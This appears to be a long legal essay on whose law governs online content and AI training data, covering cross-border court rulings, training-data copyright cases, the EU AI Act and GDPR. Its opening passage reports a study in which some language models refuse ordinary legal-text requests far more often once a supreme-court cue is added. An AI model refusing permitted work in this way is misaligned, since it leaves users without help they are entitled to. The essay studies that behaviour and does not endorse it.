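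Mentioning a legal authority can make models refuse more often, even when it makes a request look more legitimate. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes a test with 1,652 paragraphs of facts from judgments of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Adding an opening text about a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 19.0% to 40.3% across three languages, and from 18.8% to 69.0% in English. The Swiss model Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the added text. The models were small and the texts weren't political, so the test shows only that a legal cue can increase refusals in some models.

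If knowing about a law causes a model to refuse requests, then a model can over-apply that law because its developer left text about it in the corpus. A legality filter works in the opposite direction by removing text, and a crude one removes text about the law along with text that breaks it. The table lists the expected responses of three versions of a model, which differ only in their pretraining corpus, to a request for a flyer against the Thai king.

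| Pretraining corpus | Criticism of the king | Knowledge of Article 112 | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Plenty | Good | May refuse, but could write a detailed flyer |
| Without pages that break Article 112 | Little | Good | May refuse, and would otherwise write a vague flyer |
| Without any page about insults to the king | Little | Poor | Has less reason to refuse, and writes a vague flyer |

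These predictions are untested, because nobody has trained the three models. If the predictions are right, a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a developer filtered the corpus for Thai law. The model with the crudest filter might refuse least, because it would never have learned that people go to prison for such flyers.

A developer who wanted fewer refusals could delete the reports of those prosecutions, but users would then lose accurate information about how Thailand treats its critics. It would make more sense to keep the reports and use post-training to teach the model that Thai law doesn't bind a user in Australia.

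Researchers could test part of this explanation without training a model. They could invent a country and its king, then ask an existing model for a satirical poem about him. Half of the prompts would state that the country imprisons people for insulting the king, and the other half would describe an unrelated law in about as many words. The training corpus would contain neither criticism of the invented king nor state media praising him, so a higher refusal rate in the first half would have to be a response to the stated law.

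## How have courts decided whose law governs online material that everyone can reach?

Courts have dealt with conflicts between countries' laws on online material since the early days of the web, because people everywhere can open a page that only some countries forbid. Judges start from territoriality, the principle that a country's law governs acts done within its borders. But a publisher may edit an article in New York, store it in New Jersey and damage someone's reputation in Melbourne, and the principle doesn't settle which of these acts determines whose law applies.

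Judges have to decide whether they have jurisdiction, which here means the power to rule on a matter, and how much of the world their order should cover. A French court may have power over an American company and still have no good reason to decide what Americans can see.

### Nazi objects on Yahoo

In 2000, users of Yahoo's American auction site were selling Nazi memorabilia. The League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the French Union of Jewish Students sued in Paris because French criminal law forbids displaying it. Yahoo replied that its servers and most of its customers were in the United States, where the First Amendment protected the listings.

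Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ruled against Yahoo in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000). He accepted that its auction site was aimed mainly at Americans, given its currency and delivery terms, but found enough of a link with France because showing Nazi objects on French screens was an offence there and harmed the French groups that had sued. Yahoo also showed visitors from France advertisements in French, which undermined its claim that it couldn't tell where they were.

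Gomez had asked three experts whether Yahoo could block French users. The French association of internet providers told them that about 79% of its members' connections had an address identifiable as French, and that 87% of home users were with one of those members. Multiplying these gives about 69%, close to the experts' estimate that Yahoo could correctly locate some 70% of users in France. Many of the others used AOL, whose customers appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, proposed asking anyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality. They thought this would bring the success rate close to 90%, which would require about two-thirds of the users Yahoo couldn't locate to tell the truth.

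The third expert, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that users could lie about their location and asked why people all over the world should have to state it because of one French order. Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply before it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) a day. He apparently considered geo-blocking good enough even if it missed one French user in ten.

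Judge Gomez also suggested a simpler course, which was for Yahoo to ban Nazi symbols from its auctions entirely. He thought this would cost the company very little, since it already refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals. The ban would also apply to Americans, whose law allowed the sales. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's case summary, *UEJF and LICRA v Yahoo Inc and Yahoo France*, attributes a change in Yahoo's auction rules to the order, but Yahoo denied that the French case was the reason. A company may well find it cheaper to apply one rule to everyone than to maintain two.

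Yahoo also asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable. It won in November 2001 on free-speech grounds, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2004 because the Californian court had no power over the French groups, according to the index of case documents kept by EFF, an American digital-rights organisation. A larger panel of the appeals court dismissed the case in 2006. Some of the judges who voted to dismiss it thought the Californian court had no power over the groups, and others thought the dispute was premature. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the First Amendment would have blocked the French order.

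### An article read in Victoria

The question also arose in a defamation case, where the person suing wanted compensation rather than the removal of a page. In October 2000, Barron's Online published "Unholy Gains", an article that mentioned Joseph Gutnick, a businessman in the Australian state of Victoria. Gutnick said it portrayed him as a money-launderer, and he sued in Victoria. He claimed only for damage to his reputation there and promised not to sue anywhere else.

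The publisher, Dow Jones, had loaded the article onto six servers in New Jersey. It argued that web publishers should have to follow only the law of the place where they keep their servers, unless they chose that place opportunistically. Otherwise, it said, they would have to consider the law of every country on earth.

In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected Dow Jones's appeal. Four of them explained in a joint judgment that publication requires a reader as well as a publisher, because a defamatory article does no harm until somebody reads and understands it. The wrong therefore happened where subscribers downloaded the article. The four judges also doubted that a rule based on server location would make the law more predictable, because a company may keep copies in two countries or choose a country for its low server costs,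 and it is hard to tell whether such a choice is opportunistic.

The judges reasoned in the joint judgment that a publisher can nearly always tell which law matters from the identity of the person it is writing about, so it would not have to check every article against the laws of every country "from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe". A claimant can win substantial damages only where they have a reputation, and a judgment may be worth little if the publisher has no assets where it could be enforced.

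This reassurance works for defamation, and perhaps for a page about the king of Thailand, which clearly points to one country. It works less well for blasphemy or Holocaust denial, which may break the law in many countries without naming anyone. It would also be of little help to an AI developer, because a corpus mentions people from almost every country, and a developer who followed the judges' advice would have to consider almost every country's defamation law.

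### Canada orders a worldwide removal

The judges in both cases limited the remedy to one place. The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Google v Equustek*. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor called Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to build a rival device. Datalink disobeyed several court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location.

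Google agreed to remove 345 of Datalink's pages from its search results, but only on google.ca. Datalink moved the material to new pages, and Canadians could still find it through Google's sites for other countries. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada. A judge in British Columbia therefore ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results everywhere.

In June 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority that the provincial court had power over Google because Google did business in British Columbia, and that the court could therefore control what Google did anywhere if the order would otherwise be ineffective. Google objected that the order might conflict with other countries' laws. Abella called this "theoretical", because most countries would probably treat selling pirated products as wrong and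 Google could ask the court to change the order if it found a real conflict. She also thought the case was more about the unlawful sale of goods than freedom of expression.

The two dissenting judges, Suzanne Côté and Malcolm Rowe, agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have used it. Google had done nothing unlawful, and customers could still find Datalink through other search engines, links and emails. Equustek could also have gone to court in France, where it had tried to freeze Datalink's assets. The law firm McMillan's *The New Frontier of Jurisdiction* notes that the dissenters also thought the order's worldwide effect could raise concerns about comity, the respect courts show for other countries' laws and authority, but didn't explore the point.

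Google then sued Equustek in California, and Equustek didn't appear. In November 2017 the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction against enforcing the Canadian order in the United States (*Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017)). Google had also relied on the First Amendment and comity, but according to the law firm Fenwick's *California Court Holds That Orders Demanding Global De-indexing Threaten Free Speech*, the judge based the decision only on Section 230, a statute that shields online services from liability for what others post.

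Google cited this American ruling when it asked the British Columbia court to lift the order. The judge refused in 2018 because the ruling didn't show that Google would break American law by obeying. American law allowed Google to list Datalink's sites but didn't require it to.

The same reasoning would offer little protection to text in a training corpus. American law allows a developer to train on an essay criticising the Thai king but doesn't require it. If courts recognise a conflict only when obeying one country means breaking another's law, an American developer could almost never use the First Amendment to resist a foreign order to delete text that is legal in the United States. Instead, it would have to persuade the foreign court that American users have an interest in reading what their own law permits.

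Lawyers disagree about how much *Equustek* changed. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued that it encouraged Canadian courts to apply their law beyond Canada's borders. Sookman (2019), who had represented music and publishing groups in the case, replied in *The Unintended Equustek Effect* that the decision was an evolution of well-established law. His argument is reasonable on jurisdiction, since courts had long been able to freeze a defendant's assets worldwide. But a freezing order mainly affects the defendant and whoever holds the assets, whereas an order to change search results affects what everyone can find.

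### Two European rulings in nine days

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered worldwide removal twice in the autumn of 2019. *Google v CNIL*, decided on 24 September, concerned the right to be forgotten, which in some circumstances lets people in the EU require a search engine to remove links that appear when someone searches for their name, for example because the information is out of date. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such links from all its sites worldwide. Google had offered instead to hide them from people who appeared to be searching from the complainant's country.

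The judges held that EU law doesn't require worldwide removal. Many countries don't recognise this right, or strike a different balance between privacy and the public's interest in information, and EU legislators had not tried to strike that balance for the rest of the world. Google still had to remove the links from its sites for all EU countries, and to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through its other sites. But the court added that EU law doesn't forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in March 2020, noting that no French statute gave CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

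*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, decided on 3 October, concerned a comment that insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. The court held that the EU's main law on online services at the time didn't prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a comment worldwide, as long as the order respected international law. The national court could also require Facebook to remove identical comments, and "equivalent" ones that conveyed essentially the same message, if Facebook could find them without judging for itself whether they were unlawful.

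The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because both left the choice of worldwide removal to national courts and authorities. The court did not say in either ruling that worldwide removal was the right outcome, and it gave almost no guidance on what international law allows. An Austrian court could apparently order a worldwide removal, and so could a court in another EU country with a much broader idea of what counts as an insult.

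### A stabbing video in Australia

The clearest judicial argument against worldwide removal came from an Australian case. On 15 April 2024, a man stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney church. The next day, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove a video of the attack from 65 web addresses. Meta and Reddit had removed identified copies from their platforms altogether, according to the Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X agreed only to hide the posts in Australia.

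The regulator said this was not enough, because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. It obtained a temporary order requiring X to hide the video from everyone. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Geoffrey Kennett declined to extend that order.

Kennett agreed with the regulator that, under the statute, the video counted as removed only if nobody physically in Australia could see it, even with a VPN. Both sides accepted that only worldwide removal would achieve this. But the statute required only reasonable steps, and Kennett thought worldwide removal went beyond them. It would have let an Australian official decide what X's users everywhere could see, which comity normally leaves to each user's own government. Kennett would have needed much clearer words from parliament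 to accept that it intended this.

He also doubted that the order would work. Experts on American law agreed that no American court would enforce it, and the video was still available on other platforms. Removing the posts everywhere would not have broken American law and would have been a reasonable choice for X, as it was for other companies, but the regulator couldn't force X to do it.

This ruling was on a temporary order, which Kennett considered over a weekend, and the regulator dropped the case a month later. The two sides have been in court again since, but the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) was about a report that the company had failed to prepare properly and didn't address how far a removal order can reach.

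### What the judges looked for

The table sets out the link with the country in each case and the area that the remedy covered.

| Case | Link with the country | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| *LICRA v Yahoo* | Display and harm in France, French advertisements | Users in France |
| *Dow Jones v Gutnick* | Readers and a reputation in Victoria | Damage in Victoria |
| *Google v Equustek* | Google's business in British Columbia | The world |
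| *Google v CNIL* | Google's business in France | The EU, with wider orders left to national law |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* | An Austrian politician's reputation | The world, if international law allows |
| *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* | Users in Australia | Australia |

Courts most often justify applying a country's law by pointing to harm felt there. This test alone excludes little, since a page that anyone can open may cause harm almost anywhere. In the Australian case Dow Jones v Gutnick, the judges found the test easier to accept because Gutnick had promised to claim only for harm in Victoria.

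Judges can narrow the test by asking whom the publisher was trying to reach. An American appeals court did this in *Young v New Haven Advocate*, three days after *Gutnick*. The warden of a Virginia prison had sued two Connecticut newspapers in Virginia over articles on their websites. The court held that Virginia's courts had no jurisdiction over the newspapers because the articles were written for readers in Connecticut. Gutnick might have lost under that approach, although Dow Jones did have paying subscribers in Victoria. The Paris court used evidence of targeting more loosely. It accepted that Yahoo aimed the auctions mainly at Americans, but thought advertisements in French showed the company knew it was also addressing people in France.

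Once a court has jurisdiction, it can ask whether a narrower remedy would be enough. Gomez accepted geo-blocking that would miss perhaps a tenth of French users, and Kennett accepted it despite VPNs. Abella rejected a remedy confined to Canada because Datalink sold mostly to people outside the country, so most of the harm would have continued.

Comity also explains much of the difference between *Equustek* and the X case. Abella could assume that few countries would object to an order against selling pirated goods, but countries disagree about when people should be able to watch footage of a real attack. A worldwide order is easier to defend when countries everywhere share the rule behind it, which would support orders enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material but count against orders enforcing Article 112.

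### Does the internet need its own law?

Scholars debated these problems before any of the cases reached court. In "Law and Borders" (1996), David Johnson and David Post, two American lawyers, argued that geographic borders are a sensible basis for law in the physical world. Borders roughly match the area in which a government has power and in which an act has most of its effects. They also mark whose consent makes a law legitimate, and people who cross them know that the rules are changing. Johnson and Post argued that none of this holds on the internet, where a web page has effects everywhere at once and its readers cross no visible border to reach it. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place where users and network operators would develop their own rules, to which states would normally defer.

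Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, replied in "Against Cyberanarchy" (1998) that people online are still in real places and can harm others in real places. He argued that internet transactions were not fundamentally different from those by post or telephone, and that a state could regulate their local effects even if doing so also affected people abroad. Publishers would not all have to obey every state, because a state can normally enforce its law only against people or property within its reach. Goldsmith also expected technology to make it cheaper to treat users differently depending on where they were.

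The courts largely followed Goldsmith's approach. None of the judges in these cases deferred to a separate law of cyberspace, and the experts in Paris found a way to distinguish most French users from others only two years after his article appeared. But Post replied in 2002 that scale matters, because cross-border effects had once been a problem for a few large companies and were now routine for anyone with a website. Johnson and Post also seem right that people may have little warning of which laws apply to them. A small developer who puts a model online has even less chance of knowing them all than Dow Jones did.

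Later scholars have mostly accepted that states will regulate the internet and asked how far each order should reach. Dan Svantesson, an Australian law professor, calls this the "scope of jurisdiction" and argues that courts should treat it as a separate question from whether they have power over the defendant and the dispute. *Equustek* shows why, since Google contested the worldwide reach of the order but not the Canadian court's power over it. Svantesson has also proposed that a state should act only if it has a substantial connection with the matter and a legitimate interest in it, and if acting is reasonable given other interests.

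Jennifer Daskal, an American law professor, argued in "The Un-Territoriality of Data" (2015) that the place where data sits is often a poor guide to whose law should apply, because companies can move it or split it between countries without users knowing. In "Speech Across Borders" (2019), she warned that if courts routinely ordered material removed worldwide, the most censorious country could end up setting the rules for everyone. But people can often get around geographic limits on removal.

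Suppose a Thai court ordered a Californian company with an office in Bangkok to remove the essay about the king from its corpus. Under Svantesson's test, Thailand has a substantial connection with answers that people read in Bangkok. It is disputed whether Thailand has a legitimate interest in protecting the king from criticism. Even if it does, the order would probably fail as unreasonable, because it would also affect users in Boston, when the company could instead block such answers for users in Thailand. Daskal's concern about the most censorious country also counts against the order.

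### Why weights are harder to divide than pages

Most of these compromises depend on showing a page in one country and hiding it in another. An AI company can do much the same by varying its output filter from country to country, at least until it publishes the weights. A court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to block the material locally, and tolerate some evasion through VPNs.

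The comparison works badly for a pretraining corpus. No judge in these cases had to consider training data, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

All of a model's users share one training corpus, so an order to delete a page from it in practice applies worldwide, even if the judge means to protect people in only one country. Goldsmith could treat consequences abroad as a side effect of local regulation, one that companies could reduce with better technology. Technology for locating users doesn't help with a single set of weights, because no part of the weights belongs to one country. A developer could avoid this by training separate models for different countries, but that would cost much more.

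Orders to filter a training corpus for legality would also be harder to write, because they would have to describe a whole class of pages, such as everything that insults a king. The Australian notice listed 65 addresses, and even the Canadian order named particular websites. The European court allowed orders against "equivalent" comments only if the company didn't have to judge for itself what was unlawful. A company using software to search billions of pages for insults to a king would constantly have to make that kind of judgement.

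Even a precise order might achieve little, because a model can learn the same facts and arguments from other pages. The dissenters in *Equustek* and Kennett in the X case hesitated to impose an order that people could easily get around. A more effective order would have to cover more pages, which would take more lawful text away from users abroad.

The temporary order against X lasted three weeks, after which X could show the posts again. An order that short could affect a model for as long as people use it if it covered the start of a training run. Abella's assurance that Google could return to court if a conflict arose would also be less useful to a developer, who might win only after the model was finished and then have to pay for more training.

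The judges in *Gutnick* would also find it hard to find any harm in a corpus, since they held that defamation does no damage until somebody understands the words, and often only software reads the pages in a corpus. On that reasoning, defamation law applies more readily to the model's answers than to its training data.

### What a court could order about a corpus

A court's authority is clearest when the law forbids possessing or copying the data, not just publishing it. The court can order a company to delete abuse images, pirated books or unlawfully collected medical records, at least where the company holds them in that country or is otherwise within the court's power. Such an order applies to the stored files, regardless of who later uses the model. Comity, the respect courts give to other countries' laws, is hardly an obstacle for abuse images, but it could be for copyright, where countries'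 rules on training conflict.

Deleting the files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so a regulator or court may want the model deleted too. In 2021, the American photo-storage company Everalbum settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to delete facial-recognition models that it had built with users' photos. Deleting a large language model would take it away from users everywhere, including in countries where the training was lawful. A court that gave weight to comity would probably order this only for a very serious violation, and would first ask whether deleting the data and paying compensation would be enough.

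Courts could also order a company to leave a named source out of future training. Such an order would be precise and would not destroy an existing model, but it would still affect the next model for users everywhere. It would be easier to justify for a site that exists to distribute pirated books than for a newspaper that has insulted a foreign king.

A court can limit its order to its own country by regulating the service there rather than the training data. It could order the company to filter answers for local users, pay damages for harm the answers cause, or stop offering the model locally until it meets certain conditions. It could also require the company to disclose what it trained the model on, which would help a judge decide whether filtering answers was enough.

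A local order can still affect users abroad if the company chooses to change its product for everyone. A developer facing large fines in Thailand could build a filter for users there, withdraw from the country or drop the essay from its next training corpus. If it dropped the essay, users in Boston would lose it too, although no court had ordered that, and they would probably never find out.

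## Which law governs a model trained in one country and used in another?

Courts and legislators have faced this question most directly in copyright. Photographers, songwriters and newspapers have sued AI companies in London, Munich, Toronto and Delhi over models trained mainly in other countries. The judges have had to decide whether their own law applies to copying done abroad and, if it doesn't, whether it applies to the model's weights once somebody brings them into the country.

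### Why copyright rewards training abroad

Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, an author has separate rights in each member country rather than a single worldwide copyright, and each country's law governs the copying done there. For printed books, this territoriality did authors limited harm. A pirate could print where the law was weak, but the books were still copies when they reached a stricter country, and customs officers could seize them.

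An AI developer copies works when it crawls them, stores them and loads them onto chips for training. It can do all of this in one country and export only the weights. If the weights aren't copies of the works, an author in the importing country has no local copying to sue over. EAPIL (2025), a blog on private international law, describes this as forum shopping, in which developers avoid copyright by moving training to a country with more favourable rules.

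The EU's rule for choosing the applicable law doesn't remove this advantage. It lets copyright owners claim under the law of the country where they want protection, so a Hungarian publisher can rely on Hungarian copyright. But according to the legal blog TechnoLlama, Google argued at a March 2026 hearing before the EU's Court of Justice that Hungarian law could not apply in the place where training happened. On this view, a court has to consider training and answering separately, and each can fall under a different law.

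What a developer gains by moving depends on how far national rules differ.

| Jurisdiction | Rule for commercial training | Can owners opt out? | Works from pirate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, decided case by case | No general right | Disputed |
| European Union | Exception for text and data mining | Yes, in machine-readable form | Outside the exception |
| Japan | Exception for uses that don't involve enjoying the work | No general right | Not banned outright, but riskier |
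| Singapore | Exception for computational data analysis | No, not even by contract | Not if the developer knows |

American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. But one, William Alsup, thought fair use did not cover Anthropic's keeping a library of pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The other, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but expected authors with better evidence of lost sales to win many such cases.

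An appeals court has since ruled against Ross, a defunct legal research company accused of copying from its competitor Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. The federal government has sided with developers, as AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported in September. American law is therefore favourable to training, but not settled.

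Japan's exception rests on the idea that using a computer to extract patterns from a novel is different from enjoying the novel. It doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, and Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has advised that it doesn't cover training meant to make a model reproduce a work's creative expression. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, which makes it much narrower than any in the table.

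These differences give developers a legal reason to prefer some countries for training, but they don't prove that developers chose a country for its law. Chips, electricity, staff and investors also attract companies to the United States.

### A model that isn't a copy

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. By the trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It dropped its claim about training, along with another about the model's outputs.

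Justice Joanna Smith therefore never decided whether the training was lawful. In a later High Court ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she had the order record that Getty had pursued these claims up to closing submissions and then abandoned them. She wanted no one to suggest later, in Britain or elsewhere, that the court had ruled on them.

Getty's main remaining copyright claim concerned the weights. UK law forbids people to import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The term includes an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the imported weights met this definition because producing them in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

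In November 2025, Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file, but held that an infringing copy must still be a copy. A memory chip can be an infringing copy while it holds a pirated game, even briefly. Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored any of the photographs, so they were not an infringing copy, even though the developer had copied photographs to make them.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025), in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports Getty's position that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy, and quotes the judge's view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications". HLC's case tracker still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

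### Song lyrics in the weights

One week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine songs. ChatGPT had produced much of their lyrics in response to simple requests. The court found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, which made the weights a copy of them. The model held the lyrics as probabilities spread over many numbers, not as readable text, but the court considered it enough that someone could recover the words.

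The court found that the chatbot's answers were a second infringement and held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for it. According to TechnoLlama, the court granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages to be decided later.

The judges accepted that the EU's exception for text and data mining can cover the copying needed to analyse works, as Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) points out. Memorising a song falls outside the exception, because a developer can learn patterns from a song without keeping all of it. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that this stretches the idea of reproduction too far and undermines the exception, since memorisation is usually accidental. That is true of most memorisation, but an accidental copy harms the song's owner as much as a deliberate one.

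OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

### Does a legal problem travel with the weights?

Suppose a developer in California trains a model under fair use and publishes the weights, which start-ups in Manchester and Munich then download. On Smith's reasoning, the Manchester company has imported a file that contains no copies, so British copyright owners can't object to the import. On the Munich court's reasoning, the German company may have copied nine songs onto its own computer by downloading the model. The fact that the training was lawful in California would not help the company, because the copying at issue happened in Germany.

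The two rulings, which Hacker (2026) describes as divergent, rest on different facts as well as different laws. Smith found that the model stored none of Getty's photographs, while the Munich judges had seen OpenAI's model produce the lyrics. A British judge might well find a copy in a language model that reproduces a song's lyrics, and a German judge might find none in a model that can't reproduce the work. The legal risk would then depend on what each model has memorised.

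A company that downloads a model can't easily check whether it has memorised protected works. It could test for nine known songs, but not for every work in a corpus of trillions of words. An output filter that blocks lyrics would prevent the infringing answers but, on the Munich court's reasoning, would leave the copy in the weights. The surest remedy is for the developer to act before training, either by removing duplicates, since models memorise repeated text more readily, or by leaving out lyrics altogether.

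If Getty wins its appeal, the effects would be much wider than those of the Munich ruling. The legal status of imported weights could depend on how the developer made them, even if they contain no memorised works. Most commercial models trained on the web without licences would be at risk in Britain, at least where the importer had reason to know about the training. That would remove most of the advantage of training abroad.

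### A court can hear a case that its law doesn't cover

Canadian courts issued two rulings in November 2026 that seem to conflict. On 13 November, the Ontario Court of Appeal let a group of news publishers continue their case against OpenAI in the province, as The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports. OpenAI had wanted an American court to hear it. On 24 November, the Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court did so because the copying and training for Meta's Llama models had taken place in the United States.

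The Ontario case concerned whether a Canadian court had power over OpenAI, while the authors' case against Meta depended on whether Canada's Copyright Act covered what Meta had done. When the Ontario case was at its first stage, Sookman (2025) noted that the judge had not decided the Act's territorial scope. The publishers could therefore defeat OpenAI's objection to being sued in Ontario and still lose on copyright for the same reason the authors did.

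The publishers have other claims, including breach of contract. A website's terms of use might bind whoever collects its pages, wherever the copying happens, so contract law could sometimes apply to training that copyright law doesn't cover. Authors are pursuing similar claims against Meta in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta has made the same territorial argument.

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. OpenAI objected to the court's jurisdiction, saying its servers were in the United States. The court listed four questions to decide: whether it has jurisdiction, whether storing ANI's articles for training infringes copyright, whether using them to answer users does, and whether fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use, excuses either. In December 2025, a committee set up by the Indian government proposed a compulsory licence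 for training on lawfully accessed works. Developers would pay royalties, and owners could not refuse.

*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher says that Google's Gemini chatbot used articles from its news sites. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published on 3 November 2026, one of the court's advisers recommends that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

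He discusses training anyway, but stresses that some of these views are provisional. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he thinks the text and data mining exception usually covers training. Developers must not use obvious pirate sites or get around technical locks, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt. Even an objection in a site's terms of use could count as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

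Szpunar considers the relevant part of the case to be Gemini's answers. Gemini can fetch current web pages and base a reply on them, and he treats this as an online use of the articles, which EU law can regulate without breaching territoriality. Summarising the facts in an article doesn't infringe the publisher's rights, but a reply may do so if it follows the wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. He also discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but the judges won't decide that question if they follow his advice. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation.

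### Recital 106 and the price of entering Europe

EU legislators tried to use the AI Act to reduce the advantage of training abroad. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that the requirement applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training happened. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. The voluntary Code of Practice takes the same approach to opt-outs.

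Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, describes a tension between copyright law, which regulates training by where it happens, and the AI Act, which regulates models by where people can use them. Suppose a company trains a model in Singapore on a French newspaper that has opted out. It hasn't infringed French copyright, because it copied nothing in France, and Singapore's law gives no effect to the opt-out. But if it then offers the model in France, recital 106 of the AI Act implies that it should have respected the opt-out when it trained the model.

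Critics doubt that a recital can do this. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals help to interpret articles but lack their legal force, and that Article 53 doesn't mention training abroad. The article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, but that law generally doesn't forbid copying in Singapore, so a company that trains there could argue that it already complies.

Supporters answer that the duty is a condition for entering the market, an argument EAPIL traces to an article by Giuseppe Abbamonte. On this view, the EU is deciding which products companies may sell in Europe, as it does for many other goods, rather than applying its copyright law in Singapore. The Court of Justice accepted something similar for cosmetics in 2016, when it held that the EU could keep out products whose makers relied on animal tests done abroad to prove the products were safe. Unlike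 this duty, though, the cosmetics rule appeared in an article of the law, not only in a recital.

The dispute therefore depends on whether Article 53 is ambiguous enough for the recital to settle its meaning. There is a good case that it is. Developers train many of the largest models outside Europe, and a duty meant for those models would hardly affect them if the article covered only training within Europe. But a court that thought the article's meaning was clear could not use the recital to add a duty.

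Another possible basis is a wider reach for copyright itself. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* considers a test under which EU copyright would apply to online material that people in the EU can access, even if the publisher aimed it at people elsewhere. This test would cover a chatbot's answers more readily than its training, because people in the EU can access the answers but not the training copies.

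Even if the recital is effective, it doesn't turn training in Singapore into copyright infringement. The AI Office can fine a provider that lacks a proper policy, but the French newspaper would still need another legal basis to sue for damages.

The main objection in principle is that the EU is exporting its law. Japan's parliament chose to allow most training without giving copyright owners a right to opt out. A developer in Tokyo that wants to sell its model in Europe must now follow European opt-outs, and because it normally has one training corpus, users in Osaka also get a model trained under those opt-outs. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, describes this as a conflict between territoriality and the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become global standards because companies prefer to follow one set of rules.

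The developer can avoid the effect by staying out of Europe or training a second model, which makes recital 106 less intrusive than a court order for worldwide removal. But neither option may be realistic for a company that needs European customers. The objection is also weaker for opt-outs than it would be for speech. An opt-out removes a work because its owner, who may be anywhere, wants it removed, regardless of the opinions in it. If Thailand required developers to remove insults to its king before entering its market, the legal mechanism would be the same, but the state would be choosing which opinions to remove.

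### Personal data in the weights

Data protection law raises the same question of whether a model's weights contain its training data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies established in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered AI models in Opinion 28/2024.

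The Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The Board then considered three situations in which a developer had used personal data unlawfully:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators must judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful.
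- If another company uses such a model, that company should first make an appropriate check on whether the developer built it unlawfully.
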